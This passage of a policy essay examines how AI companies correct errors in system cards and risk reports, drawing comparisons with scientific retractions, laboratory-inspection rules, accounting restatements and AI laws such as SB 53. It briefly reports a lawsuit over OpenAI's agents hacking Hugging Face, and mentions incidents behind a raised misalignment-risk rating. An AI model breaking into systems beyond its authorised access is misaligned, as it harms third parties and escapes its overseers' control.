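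The August report also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. That rating describes current risk, and Anthropic attributed the increase to recent incidents and its own uncertainty, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Of the two changes, only the one about the contractors' platforms means that an earlier report was wrong.

Anthropic published the new report together with some criticism of it. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether part of the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. Claude judged the draft largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more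 detail with more time. Publishing them helped readers, but the reviewer was the company's own product, and the company released the report with faults it had already acknowledged.

### What a sufficient notice contains

A good notice gives readers the six pieces of information they need to judge whether the error matters to them without trusting the company's opinion that it doesn't.

The first is the **old and new values**. The changelog entry for Impossible Tasks says that some numbers were wrong and points to a footnote, so a reader skimming the list can't tell whether the change was trivial. The BrowseComp entry gives both scores.

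The notice should also give the **cause** of the error, so readers know where else to look. A copying slip affects one number, while a faulty cheating detector may affect every test that used it. Naming **who found the error** helps readers judge how well the company's checks work. If outsiders find most of a company's mistakes, its internal review is probably weak. Credit also gives people a reason to report other errors they find.

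Readers need to know **what the company rechecked** and what it chose not to recheck. Anthropic's admission that it had re-verified only one BrowseComp set-up is the most informative part of that entry. The company should then state **which conclusions change**, even if none do. This is especially important for a risk report, where one wrong premise can support several ratings.

Here is an invented notice for the BrowseComp change that would meet these requirements:

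> On 6 March 2026, we corrected our BrowseComp score for the best single-agent set-up from 83.97% (1,063 of 1,266) to 83.73% (1,060). Our improved cheating detector found three improper solutions that the old one had missed. We counted them as wrong and did not rerun them. We have not rechecked the other single-agent set-ups. The correction does not change any comparison with another model. The previous version of this card is available here.

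The last sentence supplies the sixth item, an **archived earlier version**. Without one, readers have to trust that the changelog is complete. GitHub keeps old versions of files automatically, so Sienicki and Sienicki could state which version of the August proofs they had examined, and nobody can accuse them of criticising text that OpenAI had already fixed. A company that prefers PDFs can get most of this benefit by leaving each old file online, clearly labelled.

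A benchmark for Iraqi Arabic already works much like this. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, describe a public leaderboard on which every published result is a dated snapshot with a hash, so anyone can confirm that the score hasn't changed. Two of its results turned out to come from technical failures. One model had scored below random chance on one set of questions but normally on another. The team publicly retracted both results, retested the models and kept the old certificates on display, marked as revoked. It later retested every model with better software and kept the earlier results in the record.

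## Getting the correction to people who relied on the finding

Someone who read a report last year and noted its main result has little reason to open it again, so even a well-written correction notice can fail to reach most of the people who need it.

In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, published a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. The paper reported a "large positive" effect on students' performance. It attracted almost half a million readers and more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Soon after publication, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi warned on LinkedIn that it seemed to combine incompatible studies. The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026, after two Norwegian scholars complained. In its notice, the journal cited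 "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and said the authors had not responded.

The retraction got much less attention. In *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn*, Riedman writes that he follows AI in education very closely and still missed it for a week. Readers who did see the notice could easily find the same conclusion elsewhere. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 meta-analyses on the subject found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. Those 14 have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month. Many teachers and officials will have based their view on several papers, and a notice corrects only one.

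### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 biomedical papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the year after retraction and 0.47 times as many the year after that. If the ratio would otherwise have stayed at 1.3, retraction reduced their citations in the second year by nearly two-thirds. Some of the citations in the first year probably came from articles already in press.

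Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Not every citation that omits the retraction does damage, because many are passing mentions in an introduction. But authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests that most of them didn't know about it.

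Articles that cite a retracted paper are more likely to mention the retraction when it is famous. Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier check of 200 articles that cited the two Surgisphere studies, in which 95 mentioned the retractions. Among articles that cited Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, the share that mentioned its retraction rose to 72% after *The Lancet* fully retracted it in 2010.

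Most retracted papers eventually stop being cited, but a few are still cited often. Of the papers retracted before 2014, about half or fewer were still receiving citations in 2018 or later, though unretracted papers also receive fewer citations as they age. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examined a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had been cited at least a year after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the sample's 2,210.

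*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) sets out to test a model that offers one explanation for why news of a retraction fails to spread. In the model, people learn a false finding from their contacts and may later learn of its retraction from another contact. Nobody tells someone about the retraction if that person has never heard of the finding, because it would be irrelevant to them. People also stop sharing news after a while, so some learn the finding and never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction. When a finding is widely known, more people have a reason to pass the retraction on.

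The model therefore predicts that well-known findings are easier to retract. Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones by journal, year, field and number of citations up to the retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations. They also tended to lose a larger share, but some of those differences could be due to chance. Oddly, the model also implies that a late retraction works better than an early one, since more people have heard of the finding by then. That is no reason to delay, because people act on the finding in the meantime.

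*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations after retraction rose more for papers with frequent news coverage than for papers with none. Some of those citations came from editorials and criticism of the papers, so a raw citation count is a poor measure of how many people still believe a finding.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

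Doctors seldom read individual trials. They rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, and on guidelines based on those reviews. A retracted trial can therefore affect treatment through documents that don't mention the retraction.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials and found that 847 systematic reviews had used 312 of them in their calculations. They reran 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and the statistical significance in 16.0%. In 68 reviews, at least one result changed enough to alter its likely conclusion, and 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews.

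In one severe case, a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery used eight trials to compare how many patients became dizzy on droperidol and on a placebo. Journals have since retracted all eight, which leaves no evidence on that question. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline that used the review stated that "the safety of antiemetics is well established", citing the amount of clinical data and the meta-analyses that summarised it. However, the figure of 157 doesn't mean that 157 sets of recommendations were wrong. For example, the same guideline did not use another affected result from the review, a comparison of droperidol with a rival drug.

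Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a routine check would have caught the problem. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so a check would have found nothing. Somebody has to go back to those reviews, and this seldom happens. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

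Authors who are told directly that they cited retracted work often don't correct their own publications. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited 27 retracted trials from one research group. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45. In 2020 they emailed authors about 86 of the publications up to three times and received replies about 44. Writing to three authors produced more replies than writing to one (62% against 40%), but no more corrections. Copying in the journal's editor made no difference to replies or corrections. A year later, only nine publications carried a correction. Every group was emailed, so the study can't show how many corrections would have appeared without the emails.

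Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should mark the affected publications until their authors have dealt with the problem. Cochrane, the network behind the Tamiflu review, now intends to do this. It is tagging retracted trials in its database and matching them to its reviews. It will add a note to each affected review while the authors work out whether the conclusions still hold. It has not set a threshold for retracting a review because the people it consulted could not agree on one. Some would retract a review if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, and others only if more than half did.

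### How a notice travels

Cochrane can do this matching because journal articles have permanent identifiers. Most have a **DOI** (digital object identifier), a code that leads to the article even if its web address changes. Publishers register DOIs with Crossref, along with a machine-readable record of each article. When a publisher retracts an article, it can give the retraction notice its own DOI and record which article the notice updates, so that a program looking up the article also finds the notice. Publishers don't always do this, but the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref also distributes, fills many of the gaps.

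Researchers mostly see this information through reference managers, programs that store papers and format citations. Zotero, EndNote and Papers all check their users' libraries against the Retraction Watch database. Zotero flags a retracted paper in the user's library and warns them again if they try to cite it. These alerts are the only part of the system that reaches people who read the paper before its retraction and never looked at it again.

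In 2024, the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, issued a recommended practice for communicating retractions, removals and expressions of concern. NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED" before a retracted article's title, give the notice its own DOI, make that notice free to read and promptly send the updated record to databases. The practice does not cover ordinary corrections.

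Some retracted papers still carry no warning. Mohasel Arjomandi found that PubMed, the main index of medical research, flags 88.8% of the retracted papers it lists, so about one in nine appears there without a flag. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label on at least one public copy.

Most system cards and risk reports are outside the system that links papers to their corrections. A typical card is a PDF on the company's website with no DOI. Corrections go into a changelog in the same file, so Crossref has no separate notice to link to and a reference manager has nothing to look up. Anyone who copied Claude Opus 4.6's original BrowseComp score into a paper in February 2026 would have had to reopen the card to learn that Anthropic had lowered the score in March. An exception is the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss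 models, which OpenAI put on arXiv. The site assigns a permanent identifier and keeps every version, but it doesn't alert people who downloaded an earlier version to a new one.

### AI models as readers

More and more people get research findings from language models, whose training data may include a paper's claims but not its retraction. Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

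In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models could be expected to identify them. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18%, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for it. The models wrongly described sound papers as retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers.

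These models were fairly small and no longer new, and they had no internet access. A model that can search the web can look up a paper's status, but it won't necessarily do so. Many of the wrong answers said only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, none of which mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

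Labels would probably help a great deal. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union laws, one as first published and one as officially corrected, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels nearly stated the answer, and the test used laws rather than retracted papers. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of problem. Still, the result suggests that the larger models mainly lack information about a text's status and can use it when it is provided.

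Chauhan proposes that conferences require papers by AI research systems to include a "training corpus card". It would record the system's sources, whether anyone had filtered out retracted work, and the date when the system's knowledge of the literature ends. The date matters because a list of retractions quickly becomes outdated.

Chauhan also proposes a score for the system's output, equal to one minus the share of its supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. A paper with 50 supporting citations, two of them to retracted studies with no warning, would score 0.96. Retractions are so rare that a system that never checks for them would often score about 0.998, so the score is useful only on topics with many retractions. A system can also get a perfect score by citing nothing.

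Neither proposal would catch an outdated figure from a system card. Such filters match papers against lists of retractions, and a corrected benchmark score doesn't appear on those lists.

### Reaching the readers of a company report

The easiest improvement would be to give every version of a report a permanent identifier. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each version of a document its own DOI, plus a separate DOI that always leads to the latest version. A researcher could then cite the exact version a number came from, and the company could link each correction to the version it corrects.

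Identifiers alone would not produce alerts, because reference managers check for retractions and most changes to system cards are corrections. A company could send alerts through a subscription feed, a file that other programs check regularly for new entries. Each entry could give the model, the test, the old and new scores, and the date, so that websites that compile benchmark results could update their tables automatically. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts already have something similar, since anyone with a GitHub account can ask for notifications when the repository changes.

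A feed reaches only its subscribers, who are probably the most careful readers. When a correction could change somebody's decision, the company should also write to the people who relied on the original. It has contact details for its customers, the evaluators it works with and any regulator it sent the report to. It can find many of the others by searching for papers and assessments that cite the result. Avenell and colleagues' trial suggests keeping expectations modest, although a message from the company that made the error might be more persuasive than one from outside critics.

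Companies should send direct notice rarely, because customers who got an email about every quarter-point change in a benchmark score would soon ignore them all. Anthropic's revision of its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low" is a much better reason to send one, because an evaluator or regulator may have cited the original rating in its own assessment. The email should name the affected claim and ask the recipient to check any document that repeats it. The company should also post the correction wherever it announced the original result, since the people who saw that announcement are the ones with a reason to pass the correction on.

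## Making correction compulsory by law and regulation

Journals and AI companies mostly correct reports voluntarily, but in some industries someone else makes that decision. A company that wants to sell a pesticide, market a medicine or list its shares has to keep records that an inspector or auditor can examine. If the records are false, it can lose its permission to sell or have to pay a penalty. The inspector can see methods that are mostly hidden from the public, so the company keeps its secrets but can still be overruled.

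### Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private toxicology laboratory in the United States. It tested drugs, pesticides and food additives on animals for the companies that made them. It carried out about 22,000 studies and did more than a third of all tests in the country's private laboratories. Regulators approved products based on its reports and seldom looked at the underlying records.

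Mistakes and inconsistencies in the safety data eventually prompted Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, to visit in 1976, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history by an association for research quality staff. Investigators found animals in filthy conditions, gaps in the data and made-up records. The raw data sheets used the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which a regulator who read only the finished report would not have seen. Exposed by CMD reports that it meant "too badly decomposed", because animals had died and rotted before anyone examined them.

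FDA auditors later examined 867 of the laboratory's studies and invalidated 618 (71%). According to ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, the safety of 15% of US pesticides came into question. Manufacturers had to replace the invalid studies to keep selling their products, and the agencies did not have to show that any of these products was dangerous.

A federal grand jury charged four IBT managers, including its president, Joseph Calandra, with mail fraud, wire fraud and making false statements to the government (*United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, indictment preserved by ToxicDocs). A jury convicted the other three in 1983, after the judge declared a mistrial for Calandra because he was ill.

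### Good Laboratory Practice

A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, and the agency wrote a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in June 1979, as RQA recounts. The rules hardly mention toxicology. They are mostly about who writes what down, and several of them are rules about correction:

- One named study director answers for each study, which follows a written plan.
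- A quality assurance unit, whose staff do not work on the study, inspects it and checks the final report against the raw data.
- Anyone who changes an entry in the raw data must leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change.
- The study director corrects a finished report by a signed and dated amendment that identifies the passage and explains the change.

The FDA can inspect the laboratory and its records. If the laboratory refuses, the agency will not accept the study as support for the product. The company may still have to submit the results, so it can't rely on a refusal to hide an unfavorable finding. A journal editor has no comparable power when a laboratory refuses.

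Federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets that they see on these visits. Companies could accept this arrangement because the information stayed hidden from the public. For the same reason, outsiders such as the Cochrane reviewers of Tamiflu later had to fight for documents that regulators already held.

ENSSER correctly objects that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. It also cites a later fraud at another contractor, Craven Laboratories, in the 1990s. An inspector can confirm that technicians gave 50 rats the dose in the plan, but a plan with too few rats or too low a dose would pass the same inspection. The rules deal with false records, and a company can mislead people without falsifying any records.

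### The GVK and Synapse suspensions

The maker of a generic medicine relies on a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original drug's large trials. A small group of volunteers takes the generic and the original, and researchers compare how much of the active substance reaches the blood. If the amounts match, regulators assume that the generic will work as well as the original. Companies usually hire a contract laboratory to run the study, and one laboratory may test hundreds of products.

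In 2014 French inspectors visited the Hyderabad site of one such laboratory, GVK Biosciences. They examined nine trials, which ran from 2008 to 2013. They found evidence of falsified electrocardiograms (heart traces) in all nine, involving at least ten people, according to Irwin Mitchell's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of 79 UK drugs*.

The European Medicines Agency then reviewed about 1,000 products, counting each form and strength separately. In January 2015 it recommended suspending those whose authorisation rested mainly on GVK's studies, according to the agency's *GVK Biosciences*. About 300 stayed on sale because other data supported them, and about 700 did not. Some companies asked for a second review, which spared one medicine from suspension, Applied Clinical Trials' *GVK Biosciences* reported. National authorities could keep a product on the market if patients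 had no good alternative, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Medicines considered critically important for patients to remain available*.

The agency said throughout that it had no evidence of harm or of medicines failing to work. GVK's defenders could add that the heart traces checked the volunteers' health and played no part in measuring the drug in their blood. India's government was annoyed enough to put off trade talks with the European Union. The agency answered that the falsification was systematic, had gone on for years and had involved many staff. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015) quotes it as saying that this cast doubt on "the reliability of data generated". If ten people faked the heart traces, which are easy to check, there is little reason to trust records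 that are harder to check.

The case of Synapse Labs, in Pune, followed the same course. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* describes an inspection that found irregular data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems. The agency reviewed more than 400 medicines, recommended suspending many of them in December 2023 and confirmed the recommendation on 21 March 2024. The suspensions covered 72 products in France. The Connexion's *72 medications used in France suspended due to ‘irregularities’* traces the first doubts to a Spanish inspector's check in 2020, so the medicines stayed on sale for about four years after that check.

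Regulators can do this without proving harm because the burden of proof is on the medicine's maker. A medicine is illegal to sell until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe. For a generic, the bioequivalence study provides most of the evidence. If that study is worthless, the authorisation no longer has a basis, and the medicine is in the same position as an untested one. Journal editors face the opposite burden, since a published paper stands until someone produces clear evidence against it.

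The rule made the makers of the 700 suspended GVK products pay for new studies because of a contractor's misconduct, even though most of the products were probably fine. Without the rule, though, a company that hired a careless laboratory would keep selling its product until someone proved that patients were worse off, which might take many years for a generic that delivers 70% of the proper dose.

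### What inspectors miss

Inspection catches less than these cases suggest. Able Laboratories, an American maker of generics, had passed several FDA inspections before investigators found large-scale data falsification in 2005, Chromatography Online (2025) reports. At another contract laboratory, Cetero, the inquiry began with an employee's letter alleging that many of the chemists were falsifying data, according to MedCity News. But good inspectors do find problems in raw data that no reader could. At Panexcell, in Mumbai, they noticed that samples from different patients were exceptionally similar (CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*).

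After the FDA found problems at a Quebec site of the contractor MDS, it let the company review its own studies. Scientific American reported that MDS misled the agency about which studies it had reviewed, leaving out tests for drugs already on the market. The FDA gave MDS well over a year to try again, but in March 2006 inspectors judged the new review incomplete and inaccurate too.

### Restating accounts

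Company accounts have the most developed system of compulsory correction. If published accounts contain a material error, one that would matter to a reasonable investor, the company must restate them by issuing corrected accounts for the years affected.

Since August 2004, a company listed in the United States has had four business days to warn investors once its board or responsible officers conclude that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts. The warning, filed publicly under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, must identify the accounts, briefly describe the facts and disclose whether the directors discussed the matter with the outside auditor. The corrected figures can follow months later, as if a journal retracted a paper at once and published the correction when it was ready. The rule's weakness is that the four days begin only when the company reaches its conclusion, so a company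 that is slow to reach one can warn investors late without missing the deadline.

A company's outside auditor sees contracts, ledgers and bank confirmations that shareholders never see. If the auditor learns that its earlier opinion was wrong, it tells the company, which must announce this within the same four days and ask the auditor to state in a public letter whether it agrees with the announcement. If the company refuses to act, professional standards require the auditor to tell regulators, and anyone it knows is relying on the accounts, that its opinion no longer holds. METR, which published its findings on Anthropic under redaction terms Anthropic had agreed to, has no comparable duty.

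Restatements used to be common. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,390 announcements between July 2002 and September 2005, and the share of listed companies making one rose from 3.7% in 2002 to 6.8% in 2005. A listed company publishes one set of annual accounts a year, so this rate is far higher than the one retraction per 850 papers in science, though many restatements are more like corrections than retractions. The research firm Audit Analytics counted about 1,800 restatements at the peak in 2006 and fewer than 400 in 2020. The total jumped to nearly 1,500 in 2021, mostly because staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, announced that many shell companies had misclassified one kind of security.

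How much a company loses by restating its accounts depends on the reason for the restatement. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004) studied 403 restatements from the late 1990s and found that share prices fell by about 9% on average over two days, and by about 20% where there was fraud. The Government Accountability Office found an average fall of only about 2% for 2002–2005. Errors may have become smaller, or investors may have got used to restatements once thousands of companies had made them. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for deliberate misreporting and found that the damage to a company's reputation was more than seven times as large as all its legal penalties combined.

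Such consequences give managers a reason to call an error small. If an error was immaterial to each earlier year but correcting it now would distort the current year's results, the company may revise the old figures in its next report without an Item 4.02 warning. In 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant, Paul Munter, noted that these revisions had grown from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Better bookkeeping surely explains some of the increase, but Munter was worried enough about the rest to warn companies against bias in judging what is material.

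### Three sets of rules for AI companies

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

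The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids any developer of such a model to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses almost identical words. Both define catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a crime committed by the AI or a loss of control. The definition excludes a false coding score unless the score bears on one of those dangers.

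| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Banned as above | Banned as above | No separate ban in the Code; fines under the Act for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission on request |
| Updating | Yearly review of the safety framework; material changes public within 30 days, with reasons; a new model report only for a new or substantially modified model | Same | New model report when the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined, with a dated changelog; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
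| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties; the company must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit | Same | Full text to the EU's AI Office unless national security law forbids it; a public summary only where needed to deal with the risks |
| Keeping copies | Unredacted information for five years | Same | Earlier versions of model documentation until ten years after release |
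| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | No retaliation; yearly reminder of the company's policy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

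Neither state law requires a company to correct a model report that it later finds was wrong. The good-faith exemption protects a mistake that was honest when the report was published. A court might decide that leaving the mistake online after discovering it is itself a misleading statement, but nobody has tested this. Even for incidents, a developer that learns more after its first report is allowed, but not required, to file an amended one. Of the three, only the European Code requires corrections, and the regulator receives its full changelog, while the public may get a summary or nothing.

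SB 53's retention rule is more useful than it looks, because if California's attorney general suspects within five years that a company used redactions to hide a weak argument, the full text should still exist. The whistleblower rule also helps, because it lets employees report any violation of the act, including a false statement about risk. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a false claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act contains no whistleblower protection (Davis Polk, 2026), which seems a serious omission given how the Cetero case came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies emerged, and credited employees with exposing 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

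### Penalties and enforcement

Both state laws were stronger in draft. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The European maximum for that company would be at least 3%, and for a company with $50 billion in revenue it would be $1.5 billion.

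Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and only from large developers. No such lawsuit appears to have been filed. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Private plaintiffs have had to sue under other laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alleges a breach of a computer-access law, and uses SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

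The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and, as a last resort, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. This is the closest AI equivalent of the GVK suspensions, but the burden of proof is different because a model does not need a licence before it goes on sale. If the evidence behind its safety report is discredited, the model stays available until the Commission acts. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

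New York will have a requirement similar to a licence from January. No large developer may then develop, deploy or operate one of these models in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the state can charge developers $1,000 a day for not having one. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. But the Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, can write regulations and require further information in the statement, so it could in principle ask developers to declare that their published risk reports remain correct.

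Penalties do little if nobody imposes them. US law has long required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day if they don't. The government had not collected any fines when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had done so on time.

### Securities law

An AI company that lists its shares, as Anthropic has, must follow the SEC's long-standing Rule 10b-5. The rule forbids the company from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with trading in its shares, or leaving out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. It covers more than accounts and official filings, so a system card or risk report could come under it if investors would reasonably rely on what it contains. Whoever brings a claim must show that the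 company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The standard is stricter for documents used to sell new shares, and buyers can recover losses from the company even if the error was innocent.

Many US courts also recognise a duty to correct. If a company discovers that a statement was untrue when made, such as a wrong benchmark score, it must correct the statement if investors still rely on it. Courts are much more divided about statements that were true at first but went out of date, such as a risk rating overtaken by a new model.

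Scientific claims can lead to liability of this kind. Investors sued Merck for playing down the heart risks of Vioxx, the drug in the VIGOR trial, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay $830 million to settle, without admitting fault. In AI, the SEC found in January 2025 that Presto Automation, which had recently been listed on Nasdaq, had misled investors about a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's finances and cooperation.

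Securities law protects investors, though, so it judges materiality by what matters to them. An error that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, or a flaw in a biological risk assessment that would never affect profits, may be immaterial by that standard even if it matters a great deal to everyone else. Still, the law can make a company choose its words with care. Anthropic stated in an amended filing for investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Duball reports that the company also warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

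### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text acknowledges "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to.

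In December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for their accord, with no penalty for missing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January.

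An auditor who reports to a board committee could catch many errors. In accounting, however, an auditor's power comes from what happens after the board ignores the auditor, and the accord as described has no provision for that case. It does not require the auditor to warn the public or the company to publish what the auditor found.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

The main objection to compulsory correction is that companies will respond to liability by publishing less, or by writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. SB 53 requires only a few summaries, far less than a long system card contains. If every extra page adds to the risk of a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will advise cutting the pages the law doesn't require.

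Research on accounting gives the objection some support. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure and found that the companies told investors less afterwards. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts, and Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies then issued more forecasts. Vague statements also carry less legal risk. US courts regularly dismiss claims based on general statements of good intentions, as a federal appeals court did in 2019 in a case investors brought against the insurer Cigna over its assurances about following regulations. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that complete silence, as opposed to a half-truth, does not violate the main part of Rule 10b-5.

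But these findings mostly concern forecasts and other optional statements, and the threat of lawsuits can have the opposite effect on the disclosure of bad news. Skinner (1994) found that companies announced large earnings disappointments ahead of schedule about a quarter of the time, but other results less than a tenth of the time, and argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason. Someone who sues over concealed bad news can claim for every day it was concealed. This effect matters more for corrections than the effect on forecasts does, since a correction is usually bad news that the company already has.

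Companies have also kept filing compulsory reports. Listed companies still publish accounts in a fixed format with figures specific enough to be wrong, and drug companies kept submitting animal studies after 1979 because they could not sell their drugs without them. The risk that companies will disclose less is greatest where the law punishes false statements but lets them decide how much to state. This fairly describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require "summaries" of risk assessments but hardly specify what the summaries must contain.

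The good-faith exemption in both state laws limits the damage. So does the FDA's decision in the 1970s to exempt the quality assurance unit's own findings from routine inspection. Inspectors can check that the unit did its work, but they don't normally read its criticisms, so its staff can write frankly without supplying evidence against their employer.

There is a little evidence about AI from the first year of SB 53. Companies have kept publishing long system cards, and Anthropic admitted in its August risk report to the gap in its bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms, which no outsider could have discovered. So the law has not silenced anyone so far, but companies have had little reason to fear it, since the maximum penalty is $1 million and the attorney general has filed no known lawsuit. The accounting research links silence to a different kind of liability, shareholder suits.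 If AI companies start cutting their safety reports, lawyers' worries about investors are likely to be a bigger cause than either state law.

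## Choosing correction mechanisms for AI safety and capability reports

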